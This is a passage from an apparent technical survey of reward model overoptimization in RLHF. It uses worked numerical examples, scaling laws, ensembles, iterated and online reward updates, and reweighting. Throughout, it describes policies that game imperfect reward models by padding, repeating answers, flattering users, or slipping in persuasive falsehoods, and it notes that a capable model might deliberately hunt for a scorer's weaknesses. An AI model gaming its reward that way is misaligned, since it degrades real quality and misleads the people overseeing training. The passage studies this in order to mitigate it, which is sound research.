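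Newer data sources also weaken the separation between agent and reward that the 2016 proposal relied on. *WildReward* learns from people's everyday interactions with language models, and its versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters beat much larger reward models on benchmarks. Its training data records how users responded to a model, whereas StackExchange votes were mostly judgments of other people's writing. If an earlier chatbot flattered its users and they reacted warmly, a reward model fitted to their reactions may score flattery highly. Freezing the reward model stops the next policy from influencing its training data but doesn't remove the earlier chatbot's influence.

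## How a frozen reward model fails as the policy changes

A reward model can agree with every judgement it learned from and still train a policy to write worse replies. An invented example with a single variable shows how. Let $x$ be the amount of detail in a reply, and suppose that the reply's true quality is

$$q(x) = 4x - x^2$$

Quality rises with detail to a peak of 4 at $x = 2$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 4$. The starting policy only writes replies with $x$ between 0 and 1, so people only label replies in that range. If the developer fits a straight line by least squares to labels spread evenly over that range, the result is $r(x) = 3x + \tfrac{1}{6}$.

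| Detail $x$ | True quality | Frozen reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.17 |

Between 0 and 1, the line is never wrong by more than 1/6 and ranks every pair of replies correctly, so it would get a perfect score on a test of such pairs. But the line has no peak, so a policy trained against it raises $x$ without limit. True quality improves from 3 to 4 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2, although nobody has labelled any replies in that range. Beyond $x = 2$, quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

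New labels would solve the problem. A line refitted to replies with $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5 has a slope of 0, because quality falls off equally on both sides of the peak, so training no longer rewards the policy for adding detail. Reweighting the old labels would not help, because none of them are for replies with $x$ above 1. A KL penalty would stop the policy somewhere, but not necessarily near the peak.

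A more flexible reward model might help, but it needs very accurate labels. Exact labels at 0, 0.5 and 1 are enough to recover the whole curve, including the peak. But if the middle label is 0.1 too low, the fitted curve peaks at $x = 3$, and if it is 0.25 too low, the fit is a straight line again. Label errors that hardly affect the fit inside the labelled range can make it very inaccurate outside that range.

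### Measuring the rise and fall

Drawing this curve for a real policy is expensive because every point takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against a frozen proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

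They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but changes the distribution of replies. The KL divergence of this distribution from the starting policy is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

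In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. The invented example has the same form as the best-of-$n$ formula, with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$.

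If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the quality of best-of-$n$ replies peaks at $d = 5$, a KL divergence of 25, and returns to its starting level at $d = 10$, a KL divergence of 100. Nobody would reach that peak in practice, because it takes about 200 billion replies per prompt. But if $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes only about 1,400 replies per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is far more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 106 to about 20. A small error in a developer's estimate of $\beta$ could therefore lead them to stop training much too early or too late. The values of $\beta$ for the two methods also can't be compared, since $\beta = 0.1$ would put the peak for reinforcement learning at $d \approx 8{,}100$.

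Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit to the same data is only weak evidence for them. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support because they chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. They don't expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold near the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size of proxy reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore did not make the policy improve much faster at first, but it let the policy change more before the improvement stopped.

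More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain. This result is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

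In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one training method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

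Experiments that use a gold reward model can't detect errors in human judgement, because they treat the gold model's score as the truth. The decline they measure reflects only the gap between the proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with different models. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from the openly available OPT family.

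The reinforcement learning formula also works for direct alignment algorithms, which have no separate reward model and instead train the policy itself to make preferred replies more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimization can therefore occur when a policy is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate frozen reward model. The same work tried correcting for reply length, often the most visible feature policies exploit, but quality still declined, possibly more than without the correction.

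Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. People make $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move up to a KL divergence of $K$ from its start. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

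$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The policy can benefit only from information in the comparisons, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, so each further gain takes many more comparisons than the last. If gains were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase them by 40%. The formula also suggests letting $K$ grow in line with $\ln(pM)$, so 500 times as much data would justify raising $K$ by only about 6 nats.

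Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with $n$ up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support the square root in particular. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fit slightly better for the same proxy. They selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy and never trained one.

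Their theory explains why quality stops improving but not why it falls. The reward model in their proof scores each reply at exactly its expected quality given the comparisons. The average score of the policy's replies therefore equals their average true quality, however far the policy has moved, so the average score can't rise while average quality falls. For quality to fall, a reward model has to systematically overrate the replies that training favours.

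### Unfamiliar replies and the search for errors

This can happen through distribution shift alone, as in the invented example. Gao and colleagues give the more realistic example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. It keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They think failures of this kind mainly cause $\beta$, and so the decline.

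Errors can also matter among familiar replies, because optimisation selects for them. Suppose that a reply's score is its true quality plus independent random noise. The highest-scoring reply is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have had lucky noise. If $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ the noise, both normally distributed, then the expected fraction of any gain in score that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

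When the reward model's error and the true reward have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, however hard one optimises. This kind of noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it, so Gao and colleagues connect it with $\alpha$ and not with the decline in true reward.

Unfamiliarity and selection usually occur together, but an experiment by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, helps to separate their effects. The researchers trained many reward models on the same comparisons, used one to choose the best of $n$ replies, and scored the chosen reply with the others. The reply was equally far from every model's training data, yet the model used to choose it gave it a higher score than the others did. This suggests that the reply was selected partly because of errors peculiar to that model.

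Neither process requires the policy to have any information about the reward model. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, which is also how the Atari agents came to collect predicted reward without playing well. A sufficiently capable policy might instead work out how the reward model scores replies and deliberately look for weaknesses. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could do this, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. A deliberate search could find errors that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, possibly without the policy moving far in KL divergence.

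### What ensembles do and do not fix

Averaging several reward networks helped in McKinney and colleagues' grid experiments, and a developer can also be more cautious when the networks disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

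The table shows the three scores for some invented replies, using half the variance as the penalty.

| Reply | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Overrated by one model | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overrated by all five | 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average wrongly ranks the second reply above the sound one, while both of the more cautious scores rank it below. None of the three scores detects the error that all five models share.

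Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$n$ sampling, they sampled up to 12,500 replies per prompt and saw no decline with either cautious score, but the average still led to a decline when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

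Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious scores reduced the decline but removed it only when the developer also added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably limited what the policy could achieve. An ensemble can therefore let a policy change more safely, but the amount of change still matters.

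Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. To test how much the members of an ensemble differ, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each one. On familiar data, the 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Training a policy against one reward model made the disagreements worse.

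Reward models that shared a pretraining run gave more similar scores, including to replies that models from other runs scored low. So ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those in Coste and colleagues' experiments. However, pretraining a language model five times to build one ensemble is too expensive for most developers.

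Even these more varied ensembles left important errors uncorrected. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members had learned the same mistaken preferences from the same comparisons, so there was no disagreement to penalise. This may also explain why Coste and colleagues, who reversed labels at random, got better results. Random reversals add no pattern for all five models to learn, whereas a human preference for long answers does.

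Much of the later work has tried to make ensembles use fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts three scoring layers on one shared network, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs that share a network or average the parameters of several reward models. In one comparison in that review, ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of adjustments throughout the network than when each had only its own scoring layer. That fits with Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since members that share more of the network are likely to share more of its errors.

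### Two frozen scorers that stayed accurate

Two 2026 papers report frozen scorers that stayed accurate while a policy trained against them. Both concern mathematics, where researchers can measure the scorer's errors on the policy's own outputs by comparing every answer with a known solution.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 27-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge takes a problem and a reply and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without access to the solution. They adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, and then froze it. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against the frozen judge for 100 steps, during which the policy produced 25,600 answers.

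The policy's accuracy on a test of 500 competition problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. An otherwise identical run with rewards based on the real solutions reached 76.9%, and one with random rewards reached 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the error in the judge's probabilities by grouping the policy's answers by score and comparing each group's average score with the fraction of its answers that were correct. The average discrepancy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that started from the same language model but read its probabilities off in the ordinary way. The new judge's average reward also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas overoptimization would be expected to push the reward above it.

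Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, took their reward model from ordinary PPO training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and developers normally discard this network afterwards. Here the reward was whether a mathematical answer was correct, so the critic learned to predict correctness from 563,200 labelled attempts. Li and colleagues then froze the critic and used its scores as the only reward for further training of a policy with 4 billion parameters.

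The critic tends to score longer answers lower even when they are equally correct, so a correction for length was subtracted from its scores. Answers that scored above a threshold then received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The correction and the threshold were both set on 512 labelled attempts and then kept fixed. Three runs with this reward lasted 310 to 378 steps, with 1,024 attempts in each step.

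The critic's accuracy was measured by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the two runs checked, the AUC changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps, and neither trend was statistically significant. After 300 steps, one of the resulting policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on real solutions and 40.0% for the policy both started from.

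Li and colleagues also tried using the length-corrected score itself as the reward, without the threshold. The table shows how these runs did on 30 problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The starting policy solved 21.2% of them. The runs in the last four rows applied different amounts of the length correction.

| Reward from the frozen critic | Steps | Best result | Final result | Change in reply length |
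|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, average of three runs | 310–378 | 25.7% | 21.2% | within 13% |
| Score, no correction | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Score, weak correction | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Score, stronger correction | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Score, full correction | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The run with the full correction had the highest peak score but the lowest final score. Its peak of 29.2% beat the best result from training on real solutions (25.0%), though it comes from a single evaluation on 30 problems. The run ended five points below the starting policy. The critic's AUC fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, while the share of attempts that finished within the length limit fell from 36% to 2%. The policy had begun repeating its answer, stating it 68 times per attempt, up from about twice.

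The policy got much worse even though the reward model had an AUC of 0.932, which would still look excellent on a benchmark. The average score would not have revealed the problem either, because it stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems for the whole run. Only a test on other problems showed the decline.

### Short runs or checkable answers

Short training can't fully explain Li and colleagues' stable runs. The runs without a threshold started from the same policy and used the same frozen critic, yet went wrong in fewer steps. An earlier run, with a different critic and no correction, lost 17 percentage points of accuracy in its first 100 steps.

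The short run is a more plausible explanation for Agnihotri and Kapoor's result. It lasted only 100 steps, and accuracy was still improving at the end, so any peak would have come later. The ordinary judge was about twice as far from the truth, yet the policy trained against it didn't collapse either and reached 75.5%. The test may therefore not have been hard enough to show what calibration protects against. The experiment also used only one random seed. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, but a scorer can last for a few hundred steps without being larger than the policy, since Li and colleagues' critic was the same size.

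The number of training steps is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Li and colleagues' policy had already trained for 700 steps, and the critic had learned from attempts made up to 100 steps after that. The policy then improved by only about a point on average. In the invented example, this would be like labelling replies up to $x = 1$ and then training from 0.9 to 1.1. A stable reward over such a short distance is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the critic would remain accurate for a policy that became much better or started writing in a new way.

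Checkable answers probably help as well. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so its label doesn't depend on how confident or long the writing is, and a capable judge can work through the problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was less accurate where checking was harder. When they trained a policy only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On a separate benchmark of programming problems, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment were right only 74% of the time, perhaps because it had to judge the code without running it.

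But checkable answers alone were not enough, because Li and colleagues' failed runs used the same kind of problems. The stable runs differed from those in their use of the threshold. Once an answer has passed, a higher score brings no extra reward, so training puts much less pressure on the policy to exploit the remaining bias. In the invented example, if any reply with $r(x) > 3$ gets a reward of 1, going beyond $x \approx 0.94$ adds nothing to the reward. Quality there is about 2.9, well below the possible 4, but training doesn't push it towards 0. The stable runs showed a similar trade-off. They never approached 29.2%, but they ended level with the starting policy instead of below it.

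A developer could also set a threshold on a reward model's scores for essays or advice. The threshold would be harder to choose because there is no known solution to show what counts as good enough. A policy could still learn to pass with replies that the reward model overrates.

Even in the stable runs, the threshold became less reliable. At the start, the share of attempts that passed was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The share of correct attempts on the training problems had risen by only one or two points, so most of the increase in reward did not come from more correct answers. The critic ranked attempts as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the policy's new attempts.

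Fresh labels reduce this drift. When Li and colleagues used real solutions to reward a random half of the attempts and the critic to reward the rest, the final gap on the critic's half was 2.6 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting their judge's probabilities with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. This would change two numbers and leave the rest of the judge frozen.

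## Updating the reward model as the policy trains

A developer can update a reward model by collecting new judgements of the policy's current outputs or by making further use of existing judgements. New judgements can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, but collecting them takes time and money and lets the policy's outputs influence the reward again. Reusing existing judgements adds no collection costs, but they don't cover anything the judges never saw.

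### Weekly rounds of new judgements

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) first tested how long a frozen reward model stays accurate. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the reward no longer reflected better replies. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

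This test needs no new labels, but it detects only errors that the two models don't share. Both learned from the same crowdworkers, so a shared bias toward long or confident answers would raise both scores. Real quality may therefore have stopped improving before 150,000 samples.

Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good replies. To collect more, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it, choosing between two replies at each turn. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 they already had on helpfulness. They called the method "online", but each reward model stayed frozen while a policy trained against it, as in OpenAI's batched method.

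Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies. To check whether extra data and better settings fully explained this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the project's first model. The other came in equal parts from that model, a version that showed the best of several replies (usually 16), and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

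The weekly updates may not account for all of the mixture's advantage, since a third of the mixture was best-of-16 data. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would make the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the replies.

The reward model still predicted considerably higher Elo ratings for the final policies than crowdworkers' choices gave them. Much of the gap came from a difference between the training and test conversations. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas during testing, the policies being compared wrote all of the assistant's turns. New labels for a policy's replies may therefore not be enough if people use the policy in a different setting.

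More data of the same kind would also not have solved a problem with harmful requests. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In this part of the data collection, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but very little about how to give a sophisticated answer. The policy had already reached the top of the range of harmlessness scores in the data. Bai and colleagues planned to change the question by asking crowdworkers to pick the best reply instead.

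### Why later labels cost more

As policies improve, their replies become harder to tell apart. The final reward model in Anthropic's project agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the first model, 70% of those from the best-of-several version and 67% of those from the weekly policies.

Meta had the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches totaling more than a million comparisons. Over time, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its distance from an even split. If judges prefer one kind of reply 55% of the time instead of 75%, it takes about 25 times as many comparisons to be equally sure that the preference is real.

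Meta's next project collected new annotations in each of six rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers made the prompts harder as the model improved and aimed them at its weak areas. For some prompts, the data also included an edited reply, ranked above the better of the two originals. Edits take more work than choices, but they can give the reward model examples of better replies than the policy currently writes.

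Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which gives crowdworkers less variety to compare. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

A developer who repeats the process has to decide what to do with the old comparisons, reward models and policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers added comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round and ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

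With a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. With four rounds it stayed positive, even when the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. The first round used the same number, so the improvement came from the comparisons being more recent. Training on all 4,000 worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, though some of that further gain reflects the larger dataset.

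Old comparisons may also have stayed useful because, in this part of the experiment, each new policy started again from the supervised model. As it improves, it writes the kinds of reply that people judged in earlier rounds. A reward model fitted only to the latest policy could guide a new one poorly early in training, as happened with the new HalfCheetah agents.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety, since a policy that almost always writes the same kind of bad reply rarely produces a good one for the corrected reward model to reinforce. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong. Updating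 the reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited the old one.

Combining small reward models from different rounds gave little benefit, but at 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as keeping all the data. For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method. Each update made the reward model accurate over a wider range of replies, but in every round the distribution of its scores moved away from the gold model's again once policy training had gone far enough.

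### Updating after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reduced the interval to 64 comparisons. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 comparisons and tested four methods:

- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the replies, and the reward model is then frozen.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, a new reward model and a new policy train from scratch, and the new policy writes the next replies.
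- **Online:** both models change slightly after every 64 comparisons.
- **Information-directed:** this works like the online method, but also chooses which replies to compare.

To choose which replies to compare, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the reward. The policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the judge saw the pair whose predicted winner varied most across the networks. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral", because these are different answers and the judge's choice shows which is better.

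All three alternatives beat the offline method. The information-directed one needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested, so only the tenfold gain has direct support.

Part of the tenfold gain comes from how the training pairs are chosen rather than how recent the labels are. The online methods train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies, while the offline method trains on random pairs. The advantage of periodic over offline training is better evidence that fresh labels help, because those two methods are otherwise similar. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods give larger improvements, but that training new models each time becomes too expensive.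 Making small adjustments to the existing models avoids that expense.

Earlier online methods had a different problem: performance rose and then collapsed. In this experiment, the training signal for a reply is the predicted probability that it beats the other reply, minus one half. If the better reply has a 70% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal. Adding 0.05, for example, would give +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy also helped, but gave worse results than adding the number.

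One possible explanation is that making a reply less likely must make other text more likely, which isn't necessarily better. Whatever the cause, the reward model had been learning from the policy's latest replies. Training can therefore ruin a policy even when frequent updates keep the reward model current.

The judge in all these experiments was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It answered immediately, whereas OpenAI's 2019 project had trouble checking its labellers' work at the speed online training required. The judge was itself frozen, and it also computed the final win rates. The experiments therefore show that online training can learn a fixed judge's preferences from fewer answers. If the policy had exploited errors in the judge, the win rate would have counted the resulting answers as improvements.

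### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model as the policy trains, without new labels. They do this because a frozen reward model can be wrong about new replies even if its developer had unlimited labels for old ones.

Suppose that a reward model can recognise long summaries but can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Judges prefer a detailed summary to a short one 80% of the time, and a padded summary to a short one 20% of the time. If 90% of the starting policy's long summaries are detailed, then long summaries win

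$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of comparisons with short ones. With enough data, the reward model learns this figure exactly. But if 70% of the long summaries are padded later in training, they win only $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ of the time. The frozen model still predicts 74%, and more comparisons from the starting policy would only confirm it.

Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because no setting of its parameters matches the judges everywhere. Fitting finds the best compromise for the replies in the data, and that compromise changes with the mix of replies, which is why the straight line fitted to a curve failed in the earlier example. A model that could recognise padding would learn both preferences from enough old data and would not need correcting.

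The correction is the reweighting remedy for distribution shift that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed, applied to pairs of replies. Let $\rho$ be the policy that wrote the labelled replies and $\pi$ the current one. A comparison between replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)\,\rho(y_2 \mid x)}$$

In the example, padded summaries have become seven times as common among long ones, and detailed summaries a third as common. If the short summaries haven't changed, the weights are 7 and 1/3, and the weighted data give the correct figure of 38%. The reward model still can't distinguish detail from padding, so it now gives short summaries higher scores, even though detailed ones would be best. Reweighting fits the reward model as closely as possible to what the policy currently writes, but training on that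 reward may not produce the best policy.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a very small network. With the weights above, three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary training stalled.

Such weights are unusable for whole replies because the ratios multiply across tokens. One of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation policies ended 18 nats from its starting point, so a comparison between two of its typical summaries would get a weight of about $e^{36}$, or $4 \times 10^{15}$, and a handful of comparisons would dominate the reward model's training. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error, but it grows in proportion to the largest weight and would be too loose to be useful here.

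They therefore flatten the weights in two ways. They replace $\rho$'s probability of a comparison in the denominator with a mixture of 90% $\rho$'s probability and 10% $\pi$'s, which limits the ratio to 10. They then raise the ratio to the power 0.001, which limits the weight to $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A comparison that the current policy is a million times less likely than $\rho$ to produce still gets a weight of about 0.986. The retrained reward model is therefore trained on almost the same data, weighted in almost the same way, as the frozen one.

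### Where the gain came from

The method nevertheless did much better than ordinary PPO. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, a small open language model, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to the gold model, compared with 62.9% for PPO with a frozen reward model, averaged over three random seeds. In single-seed runs, the method raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 47.3% to 75.4% for a larger Pythia model. On a chatbot task, it gained only about three points.

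Whenever the full method retrains the reward model, it also resets the network that predicts future reward and makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested these two changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| Same, with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
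| Same, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model frozen accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are harder to interpret because the standard deviation across seeds was 1.7 to 2.9 points, although some of that variation came from using different starting models.

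The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps to explain what moving the reference does. If the policy trains fully against reward $r_1$ and then against $r_2$ with the new reference, the result is

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 e^{r_2/\beta} \propto \rho\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

A single run against the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $\beta$ halved, would produce the same policy. If the reward model stays the same, moving the reference only weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty would be enough, and found that tuning $\beta$ improved ordinary PPO but that it still did worse than the full method.

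If retraining changes the reward model, the same formula suggests that the stages act like an ensemble, which could help even if every comparison had equal weight. This account is rough because real runs don't reach the best policy, but it could explain why there is a further gain even though the weights are nearly equal.

Varying the exponent gives some support to that reading. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO in the same set of runs. All four beat PPO, but stronger weighting didn't help more. The main ablation doesn't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show how much the weighting matters. For now, the evidence for the whole procedure is much stronger than the evidence for the weighting correction that motivated it.

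Retraining the reward model more often lowered the gold score, which was highest when the policy trained on 100,000 samples between updates, rather than 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because the network that predicts future reward starts again after each update and is inaccurate at first.

### Learning without outside judgement

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model at each training step using its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a component that estimates the average reward for a prompt. The policy generates several replies, and SAVE labels those that score above the estimate as good and those below it as bad. It discards replies close to the estimate, and skips a prompt if all the remaining replies are on the same side. Training on these labels then raises the good replies' scores and lowers the bad ones'.

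Suppose the estimate for a prompt is 2, and four replies score 3.1, 2.9, 1.2 and 0.8. SAVE labels the first two as good. If the second contains a persuasive falsehood that the reward model missed, the update makes it more confident in its mistake, and SAVE has no human labels or answer key to correct it.

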